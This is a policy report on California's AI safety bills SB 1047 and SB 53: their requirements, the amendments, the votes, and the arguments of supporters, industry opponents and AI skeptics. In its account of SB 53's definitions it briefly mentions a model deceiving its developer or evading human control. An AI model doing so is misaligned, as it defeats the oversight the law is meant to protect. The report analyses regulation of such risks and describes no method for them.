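# How critics of AI's capabilities and reliability divided over California's SB 1047 and SB 53

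## What the two bills required and who their skeptical critics were

California's Senate Bills 1047 and 53 (SB 1047 and SB 53) address the safety of the most powerful AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote both. The legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Exactly a year later, he signed SB 53, a much lighter law that requires the largest AI companies to publish how they manage the risk of a catastrophe and to follow what they publish.

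Both bills concerned harm on a very large scale, so much of the argument over them was between people who expected such harm and companies that would have paid for the precautions. Researchers and writers who think the industry oversells AI, or that AI is too unreliable to trust, belonged to neither group. They had reason to distrust both the companies and the predictions of disaster, and they disagreed with each other about the bills. The substance of their disagreement depends on what the bills required. Newspapers and think tanks gave conflicting accounts of the requirements, sometimes on points that mattered a good deal to the critics, but the texts of the bills settle most of the conflicts.

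### Frontier models and why California acted

A frontier model is one of the largest and most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Developers build one by running an enormous number of arithmetic operations over text, images and other data, adjusting the model's internal numbers (its weights) until the output is good. The same model can then write software, summarize a contract or answer a chemistry question. This generality makes it hard for anyone, including its developer, to find out everything the model can do. *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), published by the Washington research institute Brookings, describes this difficulty as one of the real problems in writing safety rules.

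The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) opened its June 2024 analysis of SB 1047 with a letter from current and former employees of frontier AI companies, who listed risks ranging from misinformation to human extinction. The bill's findings were narrower, naming biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber weapons. Anthropic (2024), which makes the Claude models, told the Assembly in July that AI systems in most cases could not yet do such damage but probably would soon, and that private companies lacked adequate incentives to prepare.

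Weapons and national security are normally federal matters, so it is fair to ask why a state should do this work. Anthropic (2024) acknowledged this in a second letter, sent to Newsom in August, but argued that Congress was unlikely to act in time. A year later, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025) gave the same reason and added that 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies are in California.

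### SB 1047 as the legislature passed it

The version that went to the governor, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied only to "covered models", which were those trained with more than 10^26 operations (a hundred trillion trillion) and more than $100 million of computing power at average cloud prices. A company could also come under the bill by fine-tuning, or further training, someone else's covered model if it used at least 3×10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. The bill included a dollar test because computing gets cheaper, so an operations test alone would have reached smaller and smaller companies over time.

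The bill defined "critical harm" narrowly. The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; the same level of loss from a model acting with little human oversight in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it; and other harms of comparable gravity. The bill left "mass casualties" undefined. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere, and harm to which the model had not materially contributed. These exclusions in effect limited the definition to marginal risk, the risk AI adds beyond what existing tools already allow.

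Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down, and adopt a written safety and security protocol. The protocol had to set out how the developer would test for critical harm, what would trigger a shutdown, and how outsiders could check that the developer was following it. The developer chose the contents but had to publish a redacted copy, follow the protocol, and put senior staff in charge of compliance.

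Before release, the developer also had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to implement safeguards. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model commercially or publicly, or use it for anything except training and evaluation. From January 2026, an independent auditor would check compliance every year. A senior executive would sign an annual statement to the attorney general, and the company would report safety incidents within 72 hours. Operators of large computing clusters had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

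The shutdown duty caused more confusion than any other. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued that it would kill open-source AI because developers cannot switch off copies that other people have downloaded. Brookings conceded that an earlier draft partly supported this reading, since it applied the duty to "a covered model" without qualification. The final text limited the duty to models and copies that the developer controls, so people who had downloaded an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can obtain, run and modify) could keep running it. The original developer still had to take reasonable care before releasing it.

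Whistleblower protection covered employees, contractors and unpaid advisers working on critical-harm risk. They could report an unreasonable risk to the attorney general or the labor commissioner even when the company had broken no law. Developers also had to provide an anonymous internal channel for complaints.

### The August 2024 amendments and what survived them

SB 1047 changed a great deal in its last weeks. The main dispute was over pre-harm enforcement, the state's power to act against a developer before any harm has happened. Anthropic complained that the July text would let the state sue for large penalties even if nothing had gone wrong. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) noted that a court could order a company to modify a model, shut it down or delete it.

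On 15 August the Assembly Appropriations Committee approved a softer version. Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, listed the changes for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that sponsored the bill. The enrolled text, meaning the final version that both houses passed, bears the list out on these points:

- "Reasonable care", the ordinary negligence standard, replaced "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause critical harm. A court could weigh, among other things, how a developer's protocol compared with those of companies making similarly powerful models.
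- The Frontier Model Division, a planned new regulator, disappeared. The existing Government Operations Agency took over its main tasks, under a Board of Frontier Models that grew from five members to nine.
- The threat of perjury charges over filings went. Ordinary civil rules on false statements to the government remained.
- Developers would publish redacted protocols and audit reports, where the earlier plan had them filing with the Division.
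- The record of specific tests fell due before release instead of before training, although a protocol with a testing procedure still had to exist before training began.
- Anyone spending less than $10 million to fine-tune an existing model stayed outside the bill. The state could later move the computing threshold but could not touch the dollar figure, apart from inflation.
- A rule requiring uniform prices for computing and models went.
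- Shutdown and deletion no longer appeared by name among the orders a court could make, though the text still allowed "any other relief that the court deems appropriate".

Customer checks by cloud companies, the 72-hour reporting deadline and the broad whistleblower rules all stayed in the bill, although Anthropic had asked for changes to them.

SB 1047's enrolled text limited the main civil penalties to violations that caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. These triggers were well below critical harm, since a single injury was enough if a violation of the bill caused it. The penalty was capped at 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30 percent after that, so the caps were at least $10 million and $30 million for any model over the cost threshold. Two published summaries don't match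 this text. Brookings wrote that the attorney general could now sue only once critical harm was imminent or had occurred. Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* said lawsuits could come only after a catastrophe, but added that the attorney general could still ask a company to stop a dangerous operation.

The attorney general could seek an injunction ordering a developer to comply with any part of the bill before anyone was hurt. Anthropic told Newsom that this power, though much narrower than before, was "still a vector for overreach". Calvin answered that California courts grant injunctions only against acts that threaten irreparable injury, which is a high bar. Both were right about the text. Penalties for retaliating against whistleblowers, and for auditors and cluster operators who broke the rules that applied to them, also required no prior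 harm. Fortune (2024) reported the bill's civil penalties as $50,000 and $100,000, but those amounts applied to auditors and cluster operators, not to AI developers.

So the state could still act early by seeking court orders, but no longer by seeking fines. This gave critics who wanted early action only part of what they wanted, and those who feared it could still object to the orders.

### SB 53 as signed

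After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened an expert group, which reported in June 2025, and Wiener rewrote SB 53 around its advice. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers two classes of company and, unlike SB 1047, does not consider training cost. A "frontier developer" has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

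SB 53 replaces SB 1047's "critical harm" with "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading the control of its developer or user. Falls in share prices do not count as damage.

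Large developers must publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how they judge whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what they do about it, how they use outside assessors, how they protect unreleased weights, and how they manage risks from using models internally. They must review it yearly and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. The law sets no standard the framework must meet, but it requires companies to follow their own frameworks, so a vague framework is easier to comply with than a precise one.

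Every frontier developer must publish a report with each new or substantially modified model, covering basics such as its intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and any involvement of outside evaluators. A "system card", the technical document that companies often issue with a model, can serve as the report. Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of risks from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set.

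A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition is narrow. Theft of weights, or loss of control of a model, counts only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass also counts, even if the only damage is to property. A model deceiving its developer is the only category that requires no harm, but the deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

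SB 53 narrowed whistleblower protection to employees whose job is to assess or manage these risks. Their protection is fairly strong, because once an employee shows that speaking up contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have imposed the punishment anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel.

The penalty under SB 53 is at most $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The United States Studies Centre, an Australian research institute, gave a figure of up to $10 million for repeated violations, which is wrong for the signed law. The figure may come from an earlier draft, because the September analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) records a cut in the maximum from $10 million to $1 million. The penalty section names only large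 frontier developers, so a company with a 10^26-operation model and $400 million in revenue has duties under SB 53 but faces no fine under that section for breaking them.

The committee's list shows that lawmakers narrowed the bill in the Assembly. They dropped independent audits that would have begun in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million, took contractors out of the whistleblower rules, and moved risk assessments of internal use from public documents to confidential ones. But they broadened the definition of catastrophe. An earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) records that the threshold in July was more than 100 people killed or seriously injured, and the final law lowered it to 50.

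### Dates, votes and a comparison

The votes and dates for SB 1047 come from its legislative history on the bill-tracking site LegiPlex. That history lists the Assembly vote as 48–16, but *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, an announcement from the office of the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, lists it as 49–15. For SB 53, the passage dates come from FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* and the last Senate vote from LegiScan's *CA SB53*.

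- 7 February 2024: Wiener introduces SB 1047.
- 21 May 2024: the Senate passes it, 32–1.
- 15 August 2024: the Assembly Appropriations Committee approves the amended bill, 11–3.
- 28 August 2024: the Assembly passes it, 48–16.
- 29 August 2024: the Senate accepts the Assembly's changes, 30–9.
- 29 September 2024: Newsom vetoes it, objecting in part that it did not rest on an empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading.
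- 7 January 2025: Wiener introduces SB 53.
- 28 May 2025: the Senate passes it, 37–0.
- 12 September 2025: the Assembly passes it.
- 13 September 2025: the Senate accepts the Assembly's changes, 29–8.
- 29 September 2025: Newsom signs it.
- 1 January 2026: SB 53 takes effect. The act names no date, so California's default for ordinary statutes applies.

The unanimous Senate vote in May 2025 is a poor guide to support for the final law, because it came before the expert report that the later text drew on, and eight senators voted no in September.

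| | SB 1047 as passed in 2024 (vetoed) | SB 53 as signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who comes under it | Developers of models over 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost, plus large fine-tuners | Developers of models over 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Harm in view | Mass casualties, $500 million in damage, or comparable harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident |
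| Safety plan | Written protocol, with a duty of reasonable care behind it | Published framework, contents up to the company |
| Release of a risky model | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban; risk summaries due at release |
| Shutdown capability | Required for models the developer controls | Not required |
| Outside audit | Yearly from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger to life |
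| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and some unpaid advisers | Employees responsible for critical safety risks |
| Penalties on developers | Up to 10% of training compute cost, then 30%, after harm or imminent threat | Up to $1 million per violation, large developers only |
| Court orders before harm | Available to the attorney general | None for the attorney general in the act; available to whistleblowers |

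### The four groups in the debate

Catastrophic-risk supporters backed the bills mainly to prevent mass-casualty or comparable harm from advanced AI. Prominent examples in 2024 were the Center for AI Safety and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's models. Industry opponents were AI companies, investors and trade groups that opposed one or both bills. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener that SB 1047 would hinder innovation and investment, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called its requirements premature and asked for a veto.

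This report distinguishes two kinds of skeptic. Capability skeptics think that current AI is much less able than its makers claim, or that present methods will not soon reach human-level ability. Reliability critics think AI is dangerous because it fails unpredictably while people and institutions trust it. Both distrust AI advertising, but they can interpret the same clause of a bill quite differently.

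SB 1047 would have required developers to test for critical harm before release and keep the records. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, opposed the bill. He has long argued that language models of the present kind will not reach human-level intelligence. If he is right, the tests check for a danger that does not exist and burden people doing useful research. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has spent years documenting how language models invent facts and fail at simple reasoning, supported the bill. Someone with that worry can doubt that the models are intelligent and still want the tests and records, because they hold a company accountable for a product it does not fully understand.

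Critics of AI's reliability would not automatically support such a bill, though. Most of the failures they write about, such as wrong medical advice or a biased hiring tool, fall far short of SB 1047's definition of critical harm, and a critic could reasonably ask why the legislature was focusing elsewhere. Doubts about AI's capabilities do not automatically lead to opposition either. In its July letter, Anthropic proposed holding companies responsible for actual catastrophes, with a published plan whose contents the state would not control. It argued that this should appeal to "honest skeptics of catastrophic risk", who could decline to guard against dangers they did not believe in but would pay if they turned out to be wrong.

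The labels overlap. Marcus is both a capability skeptic and a reliability critic. Anthropic, an AI company that feared catastrophe, refused to support the July text but decided in August that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". Few prominent participants were disinterested. Meta, which employed LeCun, gives away the weights of its Llama models and warned that SB 1047 would hurt open-source work. Anthropic, whose backers included Amazon and Google, would have been subject to the bill and helped shape its amendments. Calvin, who described those amendments, represented one of the bill's sponsors. Universities had interests too. In the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024), Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI said the August changes were an effort to appease a couple of leading AI companies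 and did little for academics and open-source developers.

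## The reasons of catastrophic-risk supporters and industry opponents of SB 1047

Most of the people who fought hardest over SB 1047 expected AI to become very powerful. They disagreed about whether companies could be trusted to prepare for that, and whether California was the right government to make them do so. Capability skeptics rejected the idea that AI would become so powerful, so they could use only some of each side's arguments.

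### What supporters feared, and how soon

The supporters' best-known statement came from four professors. Yoshua Bengio of Montreal and Geoffrey Hinton had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, with Yann LeCun, who opposed the bill. Stuart Russell teaches computer science at Berkeley, and Lawrence Lessig teaches law at Harvard. On 7 August 2024, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) told Newsom and the legislature's leaders in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* that the next generation of models could help people attack infrastructure or build weapons. They thought the danger would grow as companies built agents, systems that act without a person directing each step. They admitted that the nature and timing of the harm were uncertain but thought some of it could arrive "within years, rather than decades".

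They argued that the harm, though uncertain, was probable enough and large enough to justify testing and ordinary precautions, and that the bill required little more. It created no licensing system. Companies would assess their own risks, and a careful developer would not be liable just because a disaster happened. The professors also predicted that more capable models would be out within a year and would make it even clearer that gutting the bill was a mistake.

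This forecast's predictions about capabilities have held up fairly well. Newsom's expert group reported in June 2025 that evidence of models helping novices with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons had grown since March. Evidence that people might lose control of models had also grown, the group found in a passage that the California State Senate quoted in a press release. This evidence concerned what models might help someone do and did not show that anyone had done it.

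About 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also signed a statement supporting the bill while it awaited Newsom's decision, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill*. They expected the strongest models to widen access to biological weapons soon, and said companies could feasibly test for such dangers. Their view of testing deserves more weight than their forecast because they were better placed than outsiders to know what the tests involved. They were a small fraction of the four companies' staff, but worry inside the companies has since spread. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading companies, including some senior executives, asked the federal government to help build the tools for a slowdown, Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

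### Why supporters wanted law instead of promises

Bengio did not think voluntary precautions against catastrophe were enough, although the leading developers had already promised them to the White House and a summit in Seoul. In *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, a Fortune article answering Fei-Fei Li, Bengio (2024) wrote that society does not let drug or aircraft makers "grade their own homework" and that legal duties would put competitors on an equal footing. (Wiener's office helped to arrange the article.) Bengio also told Pillay and Booth (2024), in *Renowned Experts Pen Support for California's Landmark AI Safety Bill*, that companies racing for market share would not solve the problem by themselves.

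The homework comparison only partly fits SB 1047. Bengio praised the bill for relying on self-assessment, and developers would have designed their own tests, but an outside auditor would have checked on them every year.

Former OpenAI employees Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024) drew on their experience at the company in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*. They said OpenAI had made them choose between giving up the right to criticize it and losing millions of dollars in vested equity, and that it had released GPT-4 in India in breach of its own safety procedures. They wrote that no catastrophe had followed only because nobody had yet built a truly dangerous system. OpenAI said it had since dropped the non-disparagement terms, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024).

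Kokotajlo also told The Markup that SB 1047 would have prevented the Indian release or led an employee to report it promptly. This is doubtful. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, told TIME in June 2024 that no existing system met the bill's thresholds, so the duty to follow a safety protocol would not have covered GPT-4. The whistleblower rules did cover smaller models, but only where there was an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and an early release to a few thousand users hardly posed one. The episode better supports Kokotajlo's broader claim that a company under commercial pressure may not follow its own procedures.

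### The sponsors' different aims

The bill's three sponsoring organizations did not all support it for the same reason. One was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of a group that the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks founded to reduce catastrophic risk. Another was Encode Justice, which organizes young people against harms from AI. Sunny Gandhi, its vice president of government affairs, told The Markup that the bill would hold AI companies to the same standards as the makers of almost any other product, and that this frightened the companies because liability was "alien to tech".

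Economic Security California, a progressive group that campaigns for a broad sharing of AI's benefits, came up with CalCompute, a public computing cluster that academics and others could use without asking investors for money. Astral Codex Ten, a newsletter whose author favored the bill, described the bill as a deal that combined the group's wish list with that of the safety organizations. Teri Olle, the director of Economic Security California, told Lovely (2024), in *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*, that the bill was about more than regulation and that the question was "Who decides?" She said the people then deciding how safe AI had to be would fit in a minivan.

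The difference was one of emphasis. Olle, Wiener and Encode Justice's founder, Sneha Revanur, all told Lovely that they were much more concerned with catastrophes than with human extinction. A forecast about biological weapons is less persuasive if the models cannot help anyone make them. But Olle's question would still matter if the models were mediocre, because a few executives would be setting the safety standards for a product that millions of people use.

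The wider coalition was even more mixed. After the veto, the sponsors listed more than 180 artists, the National Organization for Women and several large unions among their supporters, in a press release quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum post *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*. One of the unions was SAG-AFTRA, which represents actors. Astral Codex Ten read its letter to Newsom as mainly about AI copying its members' voices and taking their jobs, though a later open letter showed more interest in existential risk. The policy writer Dean Ball complained that some of the actors who backed the bill dismissed catastrophic risk altogether. The sponsors also claimed the support of 77 percent of California voters. A poll whose wording both sides had agreed on found a smaller but still large majority, with 62 percent in favor and 25 percent against.

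### OpenAI's case for federal rules

OpenAI objected mainly to California, rather than the federal government, making the rules. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener on 21 August that weapons of mass destruction were a matter of national security (OpenAI, 2024). He argued that the federal government had the expertise to deal with them, and that the country would be worse protected if states competed for the few specialists available. He also feared that a patchwork of state laws would slow American companies in their competition with China. He said California could deal with biased hiring and deepfakes instead.

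Kwon supported the aim of developing frontier models safely. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticized a single provision of the bill, as Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported. Wiener was nearly right, since Kwon objected to state agencies enforcing the safety protocols but not to what the protocols had to contain.

He offered little as a federal alternative. He named three bills in Congress that OpenAI supported, which he said would give the federal AI Safety Institute a basis in law, widen access to research computing and fund AI education. He mentioned no new duty on developers in any of them. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), which a coalition of business groups sent to legislators, cited draft federal guidance from that July as proof that the federal government was acting. But the guidance came from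 a presidential order that the Republican Party had promised to repeal.

Saunders and Kokotajlo gave the better answer to OpenAI, which was that Congress could override California's law if it ever passed a serious one of its own. The bill therefore did not stand in the way of federal rules. Kwon's remaining objections are the burden of two sets of rules in the meantime and the competition for experts, and he did not estimate either.

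Kwon also warned that engineers and companies would leave the state. Bengio and colleagues had already answered that the bill applied to anyone doing business in California, so a company could not escape it by moving its head office. Saunders and Kokotajlo added that OpenAI had similarly threatened to leave the European Union over its AI Act and then stayed. Andreessen Horowitz had a better European example in Apple and Meta, which had both held back AI features there because of EU rules. Europe's experience suggests that the bill was more likely to delay products than to drive companies away.

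### Andreessen Horowitz, Google and Meta

Andreessen Horowitz wrote to Wiener on 2 August, before the amendments, and presented itself as speaking for startups. Whether the bill threatened startups was disputed, but several of the firm's objections did not depend on company size. Its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, noted that making weapons of mass destruction and carrying out large cyberattacks were already crimes. The firm also objected that SB 1047 would apply during training, even to a model that nobody ever sold, whereas American law usually regulates a technology when it reaches customers.

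Ramaswamy also made an argument about disclosure that remained relevant after the bill. He argued that if executives must describe a model's risks under threat of punishment, their lawyers will tell them to list every risk they can think of, and the public will learn very little from the list. He cited research on financial reporting, which found that past a certain point, more disclosure was associated with worse decisions by analysts. Removing the perjury threat reduced the pressure to pad the documents but did not eliminate it.

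He argued that the bill unconstitutionally burdened trade between states, and also that developers could escape it by leaving California. These objections were less convincing together, because the easier a law is to escape, the less it burdens the rest of the country.

Criminal law punishes the attacker, and supporters wanted the developer to bear some responsibility too. The California Chamber of Commerce compared this to making the designer of a powerful engine guarantee that nobody would build a dangerous car with it. The comparison was unfair to the amended bill, which required only reasonable care. But the coalition also asked whether a developer could ever reasonably release a model if it could not rule out that a stranger would later retrain it on weapons data. Mowshowitz, one of the bill's most detailed defenders, explained in *Guide to SB 1047* that reasonable care weighs costs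 against benefits, so developers would not have to make unreasonable efforts. He conceded that judges and juries would ultimately decide what it means, which might leave too much uncertainty for a company about to spend $100 million.

Trade groups led by NetChoice (2024) told Newsom that the bill's basic mistake was regulating the development of models instead of their misuse. Google and Meta wrote their own letters. The Markup quoted Google as warning that California would become one of the world's "least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, though a Reuters story on ThePrint attributed much the same warning to Meta. Neither company wrote much about the whistleblower rules in its letter.

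Meta's most serious objection was that there were no accepted benchmarks for the safety tests the bill required. According to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, accused Wiener in June of "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist". Wiener replied that the bill did not cover startups or ban open-source releases, which did not answer the point about benchmarks. The employees who signed the September statement thought that testing was feasible, but people can run a test without agreeing on what counts as a pass.

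### Anthropic's case for deterrence

Anthropic agreed with Meta that the science was immature and with the bill's supporters that the danger was real. In its letter of 23 July, it offered to support the bill if legislators rebuilt it around deterrence, so that companies would take care because they would have to pay for a catastrophe.

1. The market does not give companies enough reason to prevent catastrophes, so some law is needed.
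2. Nobody yet knows which precautions work. Anthropic's leaders had spent months on the company's own safety policy, and its first use on a product still exposed many ambiguities.
3. A state agency with no experience of building frontier models would therefore be likely to require the wrong precautions. If it could fine companies before any harm had happened, it would lock the whole industry into them.
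4. The state should instead make each company publish a safety plan and tell the truth about following it, while leaving the contents to the company.
5. If a catastrophe happens, and a plan that fell short of best practice materially contributed to it, the company should share the liability, even if someone else misused the model.
6. Companies that face this liability will look for the precautions that really work, and they know more about their models than a regulator does.

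Anthropic's proposal would still have let the state act early against a company that published no plan, lied about its plan or failed to carry it out, or against an imminent catastrophe.

In the letter, Anthropic also answered the engine comparison. If a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, courts rightly don't hold the manufacturer liable, because it has no realistic way to prevent this. Anthropic argued that an AI model is different because its developer can in principle train it to refuse, so the developer should look into the model's catastrophic uses and take reasonable steps against them. The argument is stronger for a model that the developer runs on its own servers than for one that anyone can download and retrain.

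Supporters objected that deterrence is weakest against the largest disasters. The clearest version of this argument is in a comment on the LessWrong post *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB-1047 amendments*. A developer worth $5 billion that causes $1 billion in damage can pay for it, so the threat of liability gives it the right incentive. If it causes $400 billion in damage, it can lose only the $5 billion it has. A safeguard that lowered the chance of the larger disaster by one percentage point would be worth $4 billion to society but only $50 million to the company, which would refuse to spend $100 million on it if it considered only its own losses. The commenter concluded that developers should pay for creating the risk, as nuclear operators pay penalties for unsafe practices that have not led to an accident.

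The commenter allowed that several billion-dollar accidents, well before a much larger one, might keep developers careful. The shortfall is smaller for a company as rich as Google. Another commenter suggested compulsory insurance, which would help if insurers could price the risk accurately. But neither money nor insurance undoes mass deaths, and some harms, as the post pointed out, are hard to remedy afterwards. According to the post, Anthropic's changes would remove the bill's main way of preventing a catastrophe in advance, but the same power could impose unjustified costs, and it was unclear whether the bill was good on balance.

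After the legislature made some of the changes Anthropic wanted, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained to Newsom on 21 August why it now leaned in favor of the bill. Anthropic most valued the duty to be honest about safety plans, because nothing then stopped a company from misleading the public about its tests. Amodei still worried that auditors would have to judge whether a developer had taken "reasonable care", which might bring back the prescriptive enforcement that the amendments had cut. He also criticized the bill's supporters for paying too little attention to needless burdens until very late.

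Amodei's estimates strengthened the supporters' case. He thought that serious misuse was possible within one to three years, and that best practices might be settled enough for prescriptive rules in two to three. If both estimates were right, serious misuse could become possible before anyone knew what to require. Anthropic could reply that enforcing the wrong precautions would not make anyone safer. But Amodei also warned that disclosure alone would let companies publish very weak plans and face nothing worse than public disapproval, so he wanted a stronger incentive too. A year later Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which relies on disclosure much more heavily than SB 1047 did.

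### Which arguments need AI to become very capable

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described SB 1047 in June 2024 as aimed at models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". The professors' warning and the employees' statement both depend on such models being developed. The best argument for acting before any harm occurs also depends on this, because ordinary liability is adequate for ordinary accidents.

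Parts of the industry's case also depend on the assumption that AI is or will become powerful. Kwon's claim that frontier models are a matter of national security makes little sense if they cannot help anyone build a weapon. The fear of losing a decisive technology to China likewise assumes that AI is powerful enough to be decisive. Lovely made a similar point against the industry, saying it is hard to argue both that AI will matter as much as the industrial revolution and that it could never contribute to a catastrophe. A critic who doubted AI's capabilities would have needed other reasons to oppose the bill.

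Many of the reasons on both sides did not depend on AI continuing to improve. Opponents complained about vague wording, missing benchmarks, compliance costs and conflicting state laws. Supporters' reasons of this kind included Olle's question about who decides, Gandhi's comparison with other products, and the evidence that OpenAI had broken its own rules and silenced departing staff.

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had just spent two years at OpenAI, argued in *In Support of SB 1047* that the bill would matter most if the dangers of AI came on gradually and governments had time to respond. Against a sudden leap to superhuman AI, he thought it would be like a piece of tissue paper in front of a tank. As an example of a more ordinary danger, he expected that some of the code programmers were already writing with language models would end up running dams and power stations, and that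 bugs in it would cause accidents. If a developer had cut corners on its own safety plan, he saw no reason why it should not be liable.

Aaronson and the four professors argued, much as Anthropic had, that skeptics who think a catastrophe is impossible should not mind being liable for one. This argument works for liability alone but less well for SB 1047, because developers would have had to pay for tests, plans and yearly audits even if nothing ever went wrong. In a comment on Aaronson's post, a reader named Neil raised another objection: since courts would compare each company's plan with those of its competitors, the safest legal course would be to copy everyone else's. If that shared plan overlooked a danger, every company would overlook it, and each could tell the court that it had done what was normal in the industry.

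## Skeptics who backed SB 1047 as a way to hold companies to account

Gary Marcus supported SB 1047 while doubting that the technology it covered would become truly intelligent. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, he traced this doubt to his 2022 essay, in which he argued that larger language models would not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with the full range of human abilities. He also said that adding more data had not solved the models' underlying problems. Models have improved greatly since then, so his expectation of diminishing returns has held up poorly, but his case for the bill did not depend on it.

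Marcus made that case in *Why California's AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law*, just after the legislature softened the bill in August 2024. He wrote that the changes had broken his heart, but still urged the Assembly to pass the bill and Newsom to sign it. His book on how to rein in Silicon Valley was due out in September, and he told readers that the timing could not have been better. He had also written publicly to Fei-Fei Li, an academic who opposed the bill.

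### Marcus's reasons

Marcus began with the companies' record. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had appeared beside him before the Senate in 2023 and asked for regulation, but according to Marcus, Altman's team was privately trying to weaken the European Union's AI Act. Marcus also accused OpenAI of putting less into safety research than it had promised. Lovely similarly complained in The Nation (2024) that companies whose leaders had called for regulation kept finding fault with the rules that were proposed.

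Marcus concluded that promises were not enough, and that the bill would do some good if it made even one company think harder about its actions. *Gary Marcus Wants to Tame Silicon Valley* (Hendrix, 2024) quotes his book, which accuses AI companies of wanting the public to "absorb all the negative externalities" of their products, meaning the harm those products do to other people. A company can leave the public with that harm whether its models are brilliant or mediocre. Anthropic was a less convenient example for Marcus. He criticized its leadership for warning that AI might kill everyone while building it as fast as possible, but that same month Anthropic decided that the bill was probably worth having.

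His next reason was legal. Tort law, under which people can sue those who injure them, already requires reasonable care. Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, told Marcus that SB 1047 mostly clarified a duty AI developers probably already had. He said the clarification was still valuable because tort law cannot deter people who don't know it applies to them.

Companies with large legal departments probably knew about negligence but not how a court would apply it to a general-purpose model, especially one that a stranger had misused. In 2024 there was little case law on the question, and a company could reasonably hope to win. SB 1047 would have given companies less reason for that hope in cases involving the worst harms. Anthropic saw the same benefit. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) lists "clarifying the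 standard of care" among the advantages that Amodei described to Newsom.

The bill also required courts, in deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, to consider the quality of its safety protocol, whether it had followed the protocol, and how rigorously it had investigated the risks. Marcus thought this could prevent another Ford Pinto, which Ford sold in the 1970s although its own crash tests had shown that the fuel tank could rupture when the car was hit from behind. Ordinary negligence law can discourage a company from investigating risks closely, since its findings may be used against it in court. Under SB 1047, failing to investigate would also have counted against a developer. The developer would also have had to keep its test records for five years after withdrawing a model.

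Marcus did not mention that the list of factors was one of the August amendments, as Calvin's summary shows. The amendments that left him heartbroken therefore also gave him one of his better reasons for supporting the bill. The idea partly survived in SB 53. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* noted that the safety policies companies publish under SB 53 could help judges and juries decide what counts as reasonable care.

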